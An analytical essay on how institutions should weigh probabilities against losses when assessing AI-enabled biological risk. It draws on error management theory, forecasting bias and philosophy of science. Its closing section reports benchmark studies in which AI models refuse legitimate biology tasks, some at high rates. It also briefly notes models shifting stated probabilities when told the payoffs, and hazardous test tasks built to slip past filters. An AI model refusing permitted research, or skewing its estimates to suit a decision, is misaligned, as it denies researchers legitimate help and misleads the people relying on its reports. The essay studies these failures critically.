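Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, limits the calculation of expected losses to what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as roulette, where someone knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. Gigerenzer holds that in cases like planning a war, which fall outside small worlds, nobody can meaningfully construct a probability distribution, even a subjective one. The misuse of a new technology to cause an epidemic looks much more like these cases than like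 roulette.

He also has evidence that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe tests on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, estimates how much weight each clue deserves. Tallying gives every clue the same weight. Take-the-best goes through the clues from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two schools. Regression matched the known cases best, but both simple rules made better predictions about new ones. On average, take-the-best used 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

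Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Across many samples of evidence of the same size, a method's bias is the gap between its average answer and the truth, its variance is how much its answers differ, and noise is what no method could predict. A flexible method such as regression tends to fit chance patterns in the sample, so it has high variance when evidence is scarce. A simpler method can be more accurate overall even if its average answer is wrong.

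Suppose a certain kind of accident happens in 5% of years, and three people who don't know this estimate the rate from ten years of records. The first reports the share of those years that had an accident. The other two each add ten imaginary years to the record to make their estimates less variable.

| Method | Average estimate | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ten real years | 5% | 6.9 points |
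| Add ten imaginary years, one with an accident | 7.5% | 4.3 points |
| Add ten imaginary years, none with an accident | 2.5% | 4.3 points |

Both biased methods are much better than the unbiased one, and the one that errs toward alarm is no better than the one that errs toward complacency, because the formula squares the bias and so ignores its direction. Gigerenzer and Brighton's results favour simplicity when evidence is thin, not alarm, though their subtitle, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", could easily mislead someone looking for support for inflated estimates. The method that errs toward alarm in the table need not involve a cognitive bias. If the person had good reason to expect a rate of about 10% beforehand, and held that view about as firmly as ten years of records would justify, her Bayesian estimate would average 7.5%.

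Simple rules can also help institutions. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a Bank of England paper that Gigerenzer co-wrote, compared simple and complex approaches to regulating banks. Simple methods were sometimes better than complex ones for calculating how much capital banks need, especially when data were limited or extreme losses were fairly common. Simple indicators were also often better than complex ones at predicting which banks would fail in the global financial crisis. For combining several indicators, short decision trees did about as well as regression and were easier to explain.

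A tree of this kind, which Gigerenzer calls fast and frugal, is a list of yes-or-no questions, any of which can decide the outcome. For an AI model, the questions might be whether it is better than most specialists at finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure, whether it can plan a whole project, and whether users can easily get around its safeguards. Restricting the model after a single yes produces few misses but many false alarms, while requiring three reduces the false alarms but increases the misses. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) studies such trees using signal detection theory, which Nesse also used to explain panic and cough.

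Such a decision tree is cautious because of its rule for acting, which anyone can read and dispute. People can follow the rule without believing that an attack is more likely than the evidence suggests. Gigerenzer's case against calculation therefore doesn't support inflated estimates, because if nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to an AI-enabled epidemic, exaggerating that probability is meaningless too.

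His approach also requires evidence that a rule fits its environment, which is hard to get here. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues emphasise in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that simple rules aren't rational or irrational in themselves, because their success depends on how well they fit the environment. Researchers usually learn whether a rule fits by testing it on cases whose outcomes they know. Gigerenzer and Brighton show that take-the-best performed worse than a more elaborate version of itself in one of two artificial environments, and Aikman and colleagues could use data from a crisis in which real banks had failed. There is no comparable set of AI-enabled epidemics on which to test three questions about a model.

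An institute could usefully test its rule on a substitute for attacks, such as whether volunteers complete a laboratory task with a model's help. But a rule that predicts success at the task could still predict attacks poorly. Gigerenzer warns about substitutes using the example of organ donation. Countries that register people as donors unless they opt out have more potential donors, but a comparison of 35 countries found no difference in actual donations.

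### The constraints, one at a time

McKay and Efferson accept biased belief as a shortcut only where something prevents accurate belief. An institution may fall under that exception, depending on which of the evolved mind's limits it shares.

A walker has a fraction of a second before he steps on whatever is in the grass, but an assessor with a week until a model's release has plenty of time to compare a probability with an action threshold. She may not have time for a proper experiment, since volunteers can't learn laboratory work that quickly. A deadline therefore leaves her with less evidence, which may be a good reason to delay the release or block some topics for a while, but isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

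**Computation.** This limit is more serious. Gigerenzer notes that a traveller who wants the shortest route through 61 towns has more possible routes to compare than there are atoms in the universe. Similarly, nobody could list every way that someone might misuse a model to start an epidemic. A team that adds up the probabilities of the methods it has thought of will get a total that is too low unless it adds something for the rest. This is a good reason to raise an estimate, but it would apply equally if a miss did no harm. Other simplifications make the total too high, such as forgetting one of the difficult steps in making a weapon.

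Brief training can also fix some problems with calculation. Gigerenzer taught about 1,000 gynaecologists, of whom around 80% could not at first work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After an hour's training in thinking about the numbers as counts of people, almost all could.

A frightened animal doesn't need to record separately how likely a lion is and how much harm it would do. An institution can, as decision analysis recommends, and can later check whether one judgment influenced the other. But the weather forecasters in Southeast Asia had separate rows and columns for likelihood and severity, and many still let severity affect the likelihood they reported. Institutions have the means to avoid this bias, but their staff don't always use them, which is a reason to improve the forms and training rather than defend the bias.

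**Yes-or-no verdicts.** The case for exaggeration is stronger when an assessor must give a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a company requires strict safeguards only for models that its assessors call dangerous, defined as more likely than not to provide serious uplift. An assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would do so, but that the possible losses still justify the safeguards. She can get them only by calling the model dangerous, which amounts to multiplying the odds by nine. She is in the same position as the animal that could flee only if it thought a predator was more likely than not to be there, and so benefited from a false belief.

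However, she only has to report the exaggeration, not believe it, and her colleagues can rewrite the policy so that a 10% chance is enough, which the animal can't do with its brain. Until they do, her verdict will also mislead people who use it for other purposes, such as a health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile.

Natural selection can get stuck with a poor design, but institutions can reverse a bad decision, and they have an opportunity to do so each time they assess a new model. However, they mostly lack the feedback they need to know what to change. De Lara's walker stopped learning about snakes once he started taking the detour, and a company that blocks a kind of question can't see what its users would have done with the answers. The field also has few specialists. If the same people design the tests, sit on the panels and review the results, a mistake they share can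 go unnoticed at every stage.

Institutions share some of the constraints on evolved minds, mainly the lack of information and the difficulty of imagining every possibility. These constraints make an estimate less certain, but they don't justify setting it higher than the available evidence supports. Other constraints could justify a higher estimate, such as an action threshold that can't move, but an institution can remove most of those.

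### No record from which to set the size of a bias

Even an institution that wanted a useful bias would have to decide how large to make it. Natural selection could in principle have set the size of people's bias about snakes. A tendency to exaggerate the danger twofold might have spread, while a tendency to exaggerate it a hundredfold might have died out because it left people too afraid to walk in search of food.

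For AI-enabled attacks, even a very long record would provide little evidence about the true risk. Suppose the true annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker is constant and equals one of GovAI's two figures, 0.15% or 1.0%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% on the lower figure and 90.4% on the higher one, so a decade without one barely favours the lower figure. It would take about 270 years without one to favour the lower figure by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by almost seven to one. An institute could therefore exaggerate the risk sevenfold for as long as it existed without the record providing clear evidence of the error.

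Other pressures act on these institutions, but none rewards the right amount of alarm. A company hears from researchers whose legitimate questions it refuses, and may lose them as customers, but it seldom learns that a refusal prevented an attack, which encourages it to refuse fewer questions. Analysts who expect blame for a missed attack have a reason to exaggerate the threat. The balance between these pressures depends on who complains loudest and who gets blamed, so there is no reason to expect it to reflect the actual harms on each side.

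### Ancestral costs and present ones

An assessor cannot assume that the level of caution evolution produced suits modern threats. People fear spiders, which kill very few of them, more than cars and electrical sockets. Boudry and colleagues give this as a standard example of a mismatch between evolved minds and modern dangers. Johnson and colleagues add that people can also misjudge how much harm each error would do, and may even get wrong which of two errors is worse.

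An inherited alarm isn't necessarily too sensitive to biological catastrophe. Natural selection depends on an individual's own reproduction and that of close relatives. An ancestor could die only once, so a danger that also threatened 100,000 strangers would have shaped her fears little more than one that threatened only her camp. An alarm that evolved this way could easily be too weak for an epidemic that spreads around the world. It could also be too strong where a false alarm affects many people, because it evolved with false alarms that affected few, such as when a walker mistook a stick for a snake and stepped around it.

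Boudry and colleagues give another reason not to copy evolution's priorities: selection ultimately benefits genes. A bee that dies stinging an intruder helps spread the genes it shares with its sisters but does not benefit itself. A public institute exists to protect people's lives and interests, and a bias could help genes spread without protecting either.

Dangers from AI also change much faster than brains evolve. A fear of snakes could remain useful for thousands of generations because snakes changed slowly. Even if an institution found the ideal amount by which to exaggerate the danger from one AI model, that amount might be wrong for the next model, which could be far more capable or have much better safeguards.

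### If the assessors themselves are biased

Some people in institutions may carry evolved biases into their work. If so, error management theory could help explain why a panel's estimates were too high. But an assessor who discovers that she exaggerates a danger should lower her estimate, just as someone who learns that her bathroom scale adds two kilograms should subtract them, however good the manufacturer's reasons were for adding them.

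It is hard to know which way to correct a bias. Haselton and Nettle's paranoid optimist errs in both directions, and Fawcett and colleagues show that selection can favour optimism even about an outside threat. Suppose an animal must survive 30 days before it can breed, and predators are equally likely to be common or scarce throughout. A careful animal has an 80% chance of surviving each day if predators are common and 98% if they are scarce. A bold one takes more risks but eats better, so its chances are 70% and 99%.

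The careful animal is more likely to survive a single day, with an average chance of 89% against 84.5% for the bold one. But over 30 days, hardly any animal of either kind survives if predators are common, so caution there barely helps. The result therefore depends mainly on survival when predators are scarce, which favours the bold animal. Its overall chance of surviving to breed is 37%, against 27% for the careful one. Selection would then favour animals that act as if predators were scarcer than they are.

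In an AI company, a mixture of fear and optimism could make the overall risk estimate too high or too low. Suppose the true chance that someone will make a serious attempt to misuse a model this year is 1%, and the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop them is 20%. The risk is then 0.2%. A team that fears outsiders and trusts its own work might estimate these chances at 2% and 5%. Its risk estimate would be 0.1%, half the true figure, even though it doubled the chance of an attempt. If it trusted its safeguards slightly less and estimated a 15% chance of failure, its risk estimate would be 0.3%, which is too high.

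Halving the final figure to correct for evolved fear would help the second team but worsen the first team's mistake. Checking each part separately is safer. A company can hire outsiders to attack its safeguards and count how often they succeed, which could expose overconfidence within weeks. A government institute that didn't build the safeguards has less reason to be proud of them, though its staff might overrate their own tests. The number of people who will seriously attempt an attack is much harder to check, so an exaggerated fear of them could last a long time.

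## Keeping probabilities and losses apart

Decision analysis is a way of choosing under uncertainty. An analyst lists the options, estimates the probability and harm of each outcome, and compares the options' average results. The analyst can be cautious by lowering the threshold for action without changing the probability estimate, although in one narrow case exaggerating the probability would work just as well.

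### When inflating a probability works like lowering a threshold

Take again a company that restricts an AI model only if its analysts say it is more likely than not to give someone serious help with an attack. If the possible losses justify restricting it at 2%, where the odds are 1 to 49, analysts who multiply the odds by 49 in every report will make the company restrict models exactly when it should. To make a rule that acts at 50% behave like one that acts at a lower threshold t, the analysts have to

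multiply the odds by (1 − t) / t

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a version of this result for computer programs that learn from examples to sort cases into two classes. An engineer can make a program that ignores costs behave as if it took them into account by changing the proportion of harmless examples it learns from. Keeping only one in 49 harmless examples would multiply the odds of danger in the examples by 49, which would turn a 50% threshold into a 2% one. Elkan adds that the change has little effect with some standard learning methods.

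The equivalence breaks down when the company has a second decision to make, because no single factor suits both. Suppose it should monitor a model's users more closely if the chance of serious help exceeds 2%, but withdraw the model only if the chance exceeds 20%. If the analysts multiply the odds by 49 to imitate the 2% threshold, the company will also withdraw models at a true probability of 2%. If they multiply by 4 to imitate the 20% threshold, it won't start the closer monitoring until the true probability reaches 20%.

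Officials may also have lowered their own threshold already. The table shows the true probability at which they would start to act.

| Analysts' report | Officials act at a reported 50% | At a reported 20% | At a reported 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Odds multiplied by 4 | 20% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Odds multiplied by 49 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the analysts and the officials have both allowed for the same losses, so the officials act at a true probability of about 0.04% instead of the intended 2%. A 2% threshold implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Out of 2,000 cases with a true probability of 0.05%, one would be a real danger. If one unit is the harm from a false alarm, the officials would accept 1,999 units of needless harm to avoid 49 by acting on every case.

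If officials knew about the factor, they could divide it out again, but then the analysts might as well have left the odds unchanged. If not, they would have no reason to suspect a problem, since what each group did would seem sensible to that group.

Losses should sometimes influence the probability estimate. If a statistical model is too simple to be accurate at every level of risk, its builder may do better to make it most accurate near the action threshold, which depends on the losses. But such a model is fitted to one decision, so the company above would need one model that was accurate around 2% and another around 20%.

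### Two measures against one threat

Suppose an attack would do 10,000 units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The average loss is then 10 units a year. One agency is considering a precaution that costs 2 units a year and halves the risk. Another is considering one that costs 20 units a year and removes 80% of the risk.

| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | 2 | 20 |
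| Average harm prevented if the annual probability is 0.1% | 5 | 8 |
| Average harm prevented if it is 0.5% | 25 | 40 |
| Probability at which the measure breaks even | 0.04% | 0.25% |

At 0.1%, the first measure is a bargain and the second wastes 12 units a year, although it prevents more harm. An analyst who multiplied the probability by five to be on the safe side would approve both. The exaggeration gains nothing on the first measure, which an accurate estimate already justifies. (If the first measure were in place, the second would be even worse value, because it would have only half the risk left to work on and would prevent 4 units of harm.)

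The agencies can also use the break-even probabilities to decide which disagreements are worth resolving. Someone who puts the annual chance at 0.1% and a colleague who puts it at 0.2% would make the same two decisions. If the colleague put it at 0.3%, the two would disagree about the second measure and have a good reason to look for more evidence.

Anyone who still wants the second measure at a probability of 0.1% can argue that the harm figure should be higher. The measure breaks even if an attack would do 25,000 units of harm. The figure of 10,000 may have left out the political aftermath, or the public may be willing to pay extra to avoid a disaster on that scale. Critics can examine these arguments. If the arguments are right, the higher figure should apply to every other measure against the same attack, which makes it harder to pick a number just to get one proposal through.

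### Forecasts that have to be a single number

The case for leaning high is stronger when a forecaster can report only one number. Suppose a hospital asks how many beds it will need in an outbreak. The forecaster's belief is a bell curve centred on 100 beds, with a standard deviation of 20. Each missing bed does nine times as much harm as each surplus bed, and the hospital will provide exactly the number she reports.

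If she adds one bed to her report, the hospital loses 1 unit if the bed turns out to be unnecessary and saves 9 if it is needed. Adding beds is therefore worthwhile until an extra bed is nine times as likely to be unnecessary as to be needed, which happens at the 90th percentile of her distribution. In general, if each unit of underestimation costs U and each unit of overestimation costs O, she should

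report the percentile U / (U + O)

In this case she should report about 126 beds. The average loss is then 35 units, compared with 80 if she reported 100.

She still thinks the hospital will most likely need about 100 beds, so she has no cognitive bias. Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in a footnote to *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, where they say that different losses change which single value the forecaster picks but not her probability distribution.

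The argument applies to quantities that can turn out higher or lower than the forecast, such as beds, deaths or inches of rain. It doesn't carry over directly to the chance that an attack will happen. An attack with a 1% chance either happens or doesn't, and the 90th percentile of the number of attacks is zero. A panel could treat the probability itself as the uncertain quantity. Suppose its members think there is a nine-in-ten chance that the annual probability is 0.02% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 0.82%. The average, 0.1%, is the figure to use when deciding on this year's precautions. If the panel instead reported the 95th percentile, 0.82%, the agency would wrongly buy the second measure.

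### Inflation forecasts

Forecasters at the US Federal Reserve may have leaned toward the less harmful error. In *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, Capistrán Carmona (2005) compared the staff's forecasts, which the bank keeps private for five years, with the inflation that followed. The staff predicted too little inflation before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and about half a percentage point too much afterwards. Earlier economists had found no bias because they averaged the two periods and the errors cancelled out. The journal version, Capistrán (2008), dates the overestimates from Volcker's appointment to the second quarter of 1998.

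Capistrán then worked backwards to find the losses that would make these forecasts rational. After Volcker's appointment, the staff forecast as if predicting too little inflation was four times as bad as predicting too much. Before it, they forecast as if it was only a third as bad. (He assumed that the harm grows with the square of the error, so for a bell curve a ratio of four leads to about the 71st percentile rather than the 80th.) He concludes that the published forecasts were not what the bank expected, and that anyone who wants to know its expectations has to remove the bias first.

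That is hard to do from outside. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that the usual tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who loses more from one kind of error than the other. Capistrán argues that other explanations, such as slow learning, don't fit a bias that lasted so long and changed direction. Caunedo and colleagues accept that one error was worse for the bank than the other, but trace most of the later overestimation to the few years in which Volcker was bringing inflation down. After that, the two errors seem to have been about equally bad. When they also allowed errors about inflation, growth and unemployment to make one another worse, the apparent bias in the unemployment forecasts almost disappeared.

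Economists with decades of quarterly forecasts still disagree about when and why the bank skewed them. Readers of a forecast about AI-enabled epidemics would have no such series, and if the forecasters had raised their estimate without saying so, nobody else could work out by how much.

Forecasters may also skew a forecast to avoid losses of their own, such as criticism, and the skew may do the public no good. Capistrán quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, who recalled that a central bank takes "far more political heat" for acting early against inflation than for acting early against unemployment.

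The lean also did not last. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, report that the staff significantly underestimated how much inflation would rise after the pandemic and how long the rise would continue.

### Rain forecasts

Commercial rain forecasts are a more familiar example. *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012), by the climate scientist Judith Curry, reproduces parts of an article by the statistician Nate Silver. According to Silver, when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. People don't mind carrying an umbrella on a dry day, but they blame the forecaster if rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice-president of the channel, said that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

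Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the channel's forecasts with the actual weather at 42 places in the United States over 14 months. Of the almost 5,000 same-day forecasts that gave a 20% chance of rain, 5.5% were followed by rain. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

Bickel and Kim suggest a technical cause for the bias, rather than concern about spoiled picnics. The channel's forecasters didn't edit the probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers. The program seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as much the same, because they all counted as dry. The bias was toward the less harmful error, as error management theory would predict, but it may have been partly an unintended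 effect of the software.

The Weather Channel's bias also changed over time. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's forecast chance of rain averaged about 21%, slightly below the 22% of periods in which it rained, although its next-day forecasts were still a little too high.

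A forecaster who says 20% when the true chance of rain is 5.5% multiplies the odds by about 4.3. This helps listeners who should take an umbrella at 5.5% but bother only when they hear 20%. But a road crew that should postpone work if the chance of rain exceeds 15% will lose a day that had a 94.5% chance of being dry. Bickel and colleagues think most people take these forecasts at face value and that few would know how to correct them.

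### Publishing the whole distribution

The hospital forecaster has to report a number above her best guess only because she is allowed to report just one. If she publishes her whole distribution, the hospital can read off the 90th percentile and prepare 126 beds, while an accountant for whom the two errors are equally bad can budget for 100. If the forecaster publishes only the 126, the accountant will budget for too many beds. A cautious hospital manager who takes 126 for her best guess might also add another 26 as a safety margin and prepare 152 beds, which would raise the hospital's average loss from 35 units to about 52.

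A 1997 flood shows what a single number can leave out. In Silver's account, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would reach 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. The service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but it told the public only the 49-foot figure because its forecasters feared that people would lose confidence in an uncertain forecast. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. Silver thinks residents might have prevented the flood by raising the levees with sandbags or diverting the water.

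A forecaster who leaned high might have helped. The 65th percentile was 52 feet, so she would have predicted a flood if underestimating the river was at least twice as bad as overestimating it. But the 35% chance of a flood would have been more useful than any single height. A city council could have weighed it against the price of sandbags, and a family could have used it to decide whether to move the furniture upstairs. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty generally reduces a forecast's quality and value more than anything else does.

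A distribution can also show whether more research is worthwhile, which an average or an inflated figure cannot. Take the panel that thinks the annual probability of an attack is either 0.02% or 0.82%. Using the average of 0.1%, the agencies should buy the first measure, for a net gain of 3 units a year. If they knew the probability was 0.02%, they would buy neither measure. If they knew it was 0.82%, they would buy both, which together would remove 90% of the risk, for a net gain of about 52 units a year. The higher probability has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, so agencies that knew the answer would gain about 5.2 units a year on average. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 2.2 units a year, the difference between 5.2 and 3.

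Publishing a distribution doesn't stop people from inflating it. Volunteers in a study by Harris and colleagues gave higher estimates when a farmer was going to act on them, and the language models that Yamin and colleagues tested changed their stated probabilities when given the payoffs. An institution can guard against this by collecting and recording the probabilities before telling anyone which decision depends on them. This is harder with experts on biological weapons, who can usually guess what the decision is.

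### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Keeping probabilities and losses apart suggests a division of labour, in which scientists supply the probabilities and officials weigh the losses. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) denied that scientists could avoid judging how serious a mistake would be. He assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on what would happen if she were wrong. She should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't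 set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves that question.

Rudner expected the reply that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. She must have decided that her evidence for that was good enough, so reporting a probability also requires a value judgment.

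Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that if Rudner is right that accepting a hypothesis depends on the consequences of being wrong, then scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know what all the consequences will be. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate a monkey but not a child. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will mislead either the vet or the doctor.

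Jeffrey points out that using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it leads to the wrong decision in every case that calls for a less strict one. If the scientist rejects the vaccine for the child's sake, the monkey goes unprotected for no good reason. The company that monitors at 2% and withdraws at 20% faces the same problem, as does any institution that tries to be safe by always assuming the worst. Jeffrey's solution is to give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide, or to make a separate decision for each.

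Jeffrey also explains how someone can commit to a course of action without believing it will succeed. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that he isn't sure inquiry leads to knowledge but insists that people should inquire anyway. Jeffrey treats this as a calculation in which even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success justifies inquiry if knowledge is valuable enough. He says the faith involved is a commitment to act, not an intellectual acceptance that inquiry leads to knowledge. People can commit in the same way to preparing for an epidemic they think is improbable.

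Jeffrey was less successful against Rudner's claim that reporting a probability also means accepting a hypothesis. He replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. He allowed that such problems might defeat his own proposal, but thought Rudner's would still fail.

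Rudner seems to be right that values affect the work behind a probability. An analyst has to decide when she has studied a question long enough to publish an estimate of 1%, and she should study it longer if a mistake could contribute to 100,000 deaths. But further study could move her estimate down as easily as up. The seriousness of a mistake is a reason to look for better evidence, but it isn't evidence that the danger is more probable. Rudner also wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, and complained that making them unconsciously leaves part of scientific method out of control. Quietly rounding up a probability is a good example of what he complained about.

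His conclusion is more convincing for advisers who can't choose the form of their answer. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but revives it for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by reexamining how they must communicate their results. The weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, for example, had to put every warning into one of four likelihood rows. A forecaster whose estimate falls on the border between two rows has to choose one, and she can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. That might justify moving a borderline case up by one row, but not moving a case from the middle of one row into the next. If the form also had a space for her numerical estimate, she wouldn't have to let the potential harm affect her answer.

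### When no single probability is justified

Jeffrey's proposal requires scientists to have a probability to report. He noted that the most influential statisticians of his time thought there was often no reasonable basis for one, and Gigerenzer says much the same about decisions like planning a war. People who study such decisions call it deep uncertainty when experts don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Two biologists who have read the same evidence might put the chance that a model provides serious uplift at 5% and 40%, and neither may be able to show that the other is unreasonable.

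The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, a rule for choosing without probabilities. Under this rule, people pick the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Jeffrey calls it a counsel of extreme pessimism, because anyone who follows it acts as if the probabilities were set to do them as much harm as possible. But people have different interests, so the same world would have to be the worst possible one for each of them. Jeffrey concedes that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when.

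Imprecise probability keeps more of the evidence. An assessor who uses it works with a set of probabilities that the evidence allows, often written as a range, instead of a single figure. She updates each probability by Bayes' rule and checks whether they all lead to the same decision.

Suppose the panel members' estimates of the chance of serious uplift range from 5% to 40%, and the action threshold is 10%. The range includes the threshold, so the panel can't agree on whether to act. It then tests the model and gets a result that is three times as probable if the model provides serious uplift as if it doesn't. Tripling the odds moves the range to between 14% and 67%. The members still disagree widely about the probability, but they now all agree that the company should act. An equally strong result in the other direction would have moved the range to between 2% and 18%, and they would still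 disagree about what to do.

The same method applies to the two measures described earlier. If the annual chance of an attack is between 0.05% and 0.5%, the first measure prevents between 2.5 and 25 units of harm a year and costs 2, so it is worthwhile throughout the range. The second prevents between 4 and 40 and costs 20, so whether it is worthwhile depends on where in the range the chance falls.

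The agency then needs another rule. It could wait for better evidence, average the probabilities in the range, or use only the highest one, in which case it would buy the second measure. Caunedo and colleagues cite a theory that the Federal Reserve's policymakers do something similar, making worst-case forecasts when they aren't sure which economic model is right. An agency that uses the highest probability is as cautious as one that reports 0.5% as its best estimate. But if it publishes the range and the rule, a health ministry that needs the figure for something else can still see that the probability might be ten times lower.

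Worst-case rules are awkward to apply to ranges because they use only the upper limit. An assessor who realises that she knows less than she thought should widen her range, but this raises the upper limit and leads her to recommend stronger precautions. Rudner's objection also applies here, since someone has to decide that the range stops at 40% and not at 45%, and a cautious assessor could inflate the upper limit as easily as a single estimate. A panel can make this harder to hide by publishing every member's figure, so that readers can see whether the 40% came from one person or from most of them.

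## What false alarms about AI and biology cost

Nesse's animal uses 100 calories when it runs from a harmless noise, and Haselton and Nettle's walker loses 1 unit when he steps around a stick. Both arguments for erring toward alarm depend on this loss being small. An unfounded alarm about AI and biology can lead a company to turn away legitimate biologists or hold back a useful model. It can also divert money from other health risks, draw attackers' attention to a method, and make people take the next warning less seriously. Most of this harm falls on people who had no say in raising the alarm. Researchers measured refusals in some detail during 2026, but they seem to have measured hardly any of the other harms.

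A precaution can also endanger lives. Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar, accepts that buying smoke alarms and wearing seat belts is sensible. But he argues that the precautionary principle gives regulators no direction, because taken literally it forbids both regulation and inaction. A model that refuses to help design a vaccine might frustrate an attacker or leave people unvaccinated, so developers can't use "better safe than sorry" to decide whether it should refuse.

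### Refusals of legitimate biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target. In the benign version, the target was an ordinary human protein. In the riskiest, it was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated pathogen. The table shows how often six of the models refused.

| Model | Benign version | Riskiest version |
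|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% |

On this test, refusals of the benign tasks rose by 43 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Refusals of the riskiest tasks couldn't rise because they were already at 100%. Stricter refusals that prevent no additional harm aren't worthwhile, however likely an attack is. The riskiest tasks also described legitimate research, so some of those refusals may have been false alarms too.

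*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 144 acceptable biology questions, and most models answered more than 98% of them. The strictest model answered 76%, and its refusals were concentrated among questions that touched on risky subjects without asking for anything dangerous.

At least one later model has been much stricter. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the same kind of question on 29 October 2026 and 57% a week later. It answered about 28 more of the 144 questions while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous questions. The extra refusals in October therefore gave almost no protection that the test could detect. However, the test asks each question separately, so it can't show how well either version of the filter would stop a user who kept trying to get around it.

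Google seems to have tightened a filter with very little effect on acceptable questions. When Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusals of hazardous questions had risen from 46% to 74%, while its answers to acceptable ones had changed by no more than about two points. This is like giving Nesse's animal better hearing. How much a cautious filter interferes with acceptable questions depends heavily on how well it can distinguish them from hazardous ones.

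Filters often can't tell routine requests from hazardous ones when the danger isn't in the wording. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was a request for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One hazardous task was a request to produce a protein that only someone who examined the attached file would know was toxic. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones.

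Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. A refusal was therefore weak evidence that the request was legitimate (the likelihood ratio for danger was below 1). Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to get past simple filters, which made the test hard, but a competent attacker would do the same. They also don't consider the routine tasks perfectly safe, and accept that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

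A refusal does more damage in the middle of a long project, because it can stop all the work that depends on that step. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of refusing at each of ten steps, it will fail to finish about 40% of projects.

None of these figures measures the harm to research or the benefit of the safeguards. A biologist who gets a refusal might rephrase the question, consult a textbook or give up on an experiment, and the tests count all three the same way. The tests also use far more borderline questions than most biologists would ask. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes safeguards for biology assistants that exceeded a preset 20% limit on false alarms for harmless requests. It doesn't claim that they reduced biological risk, because it measured no real-world outcomes.

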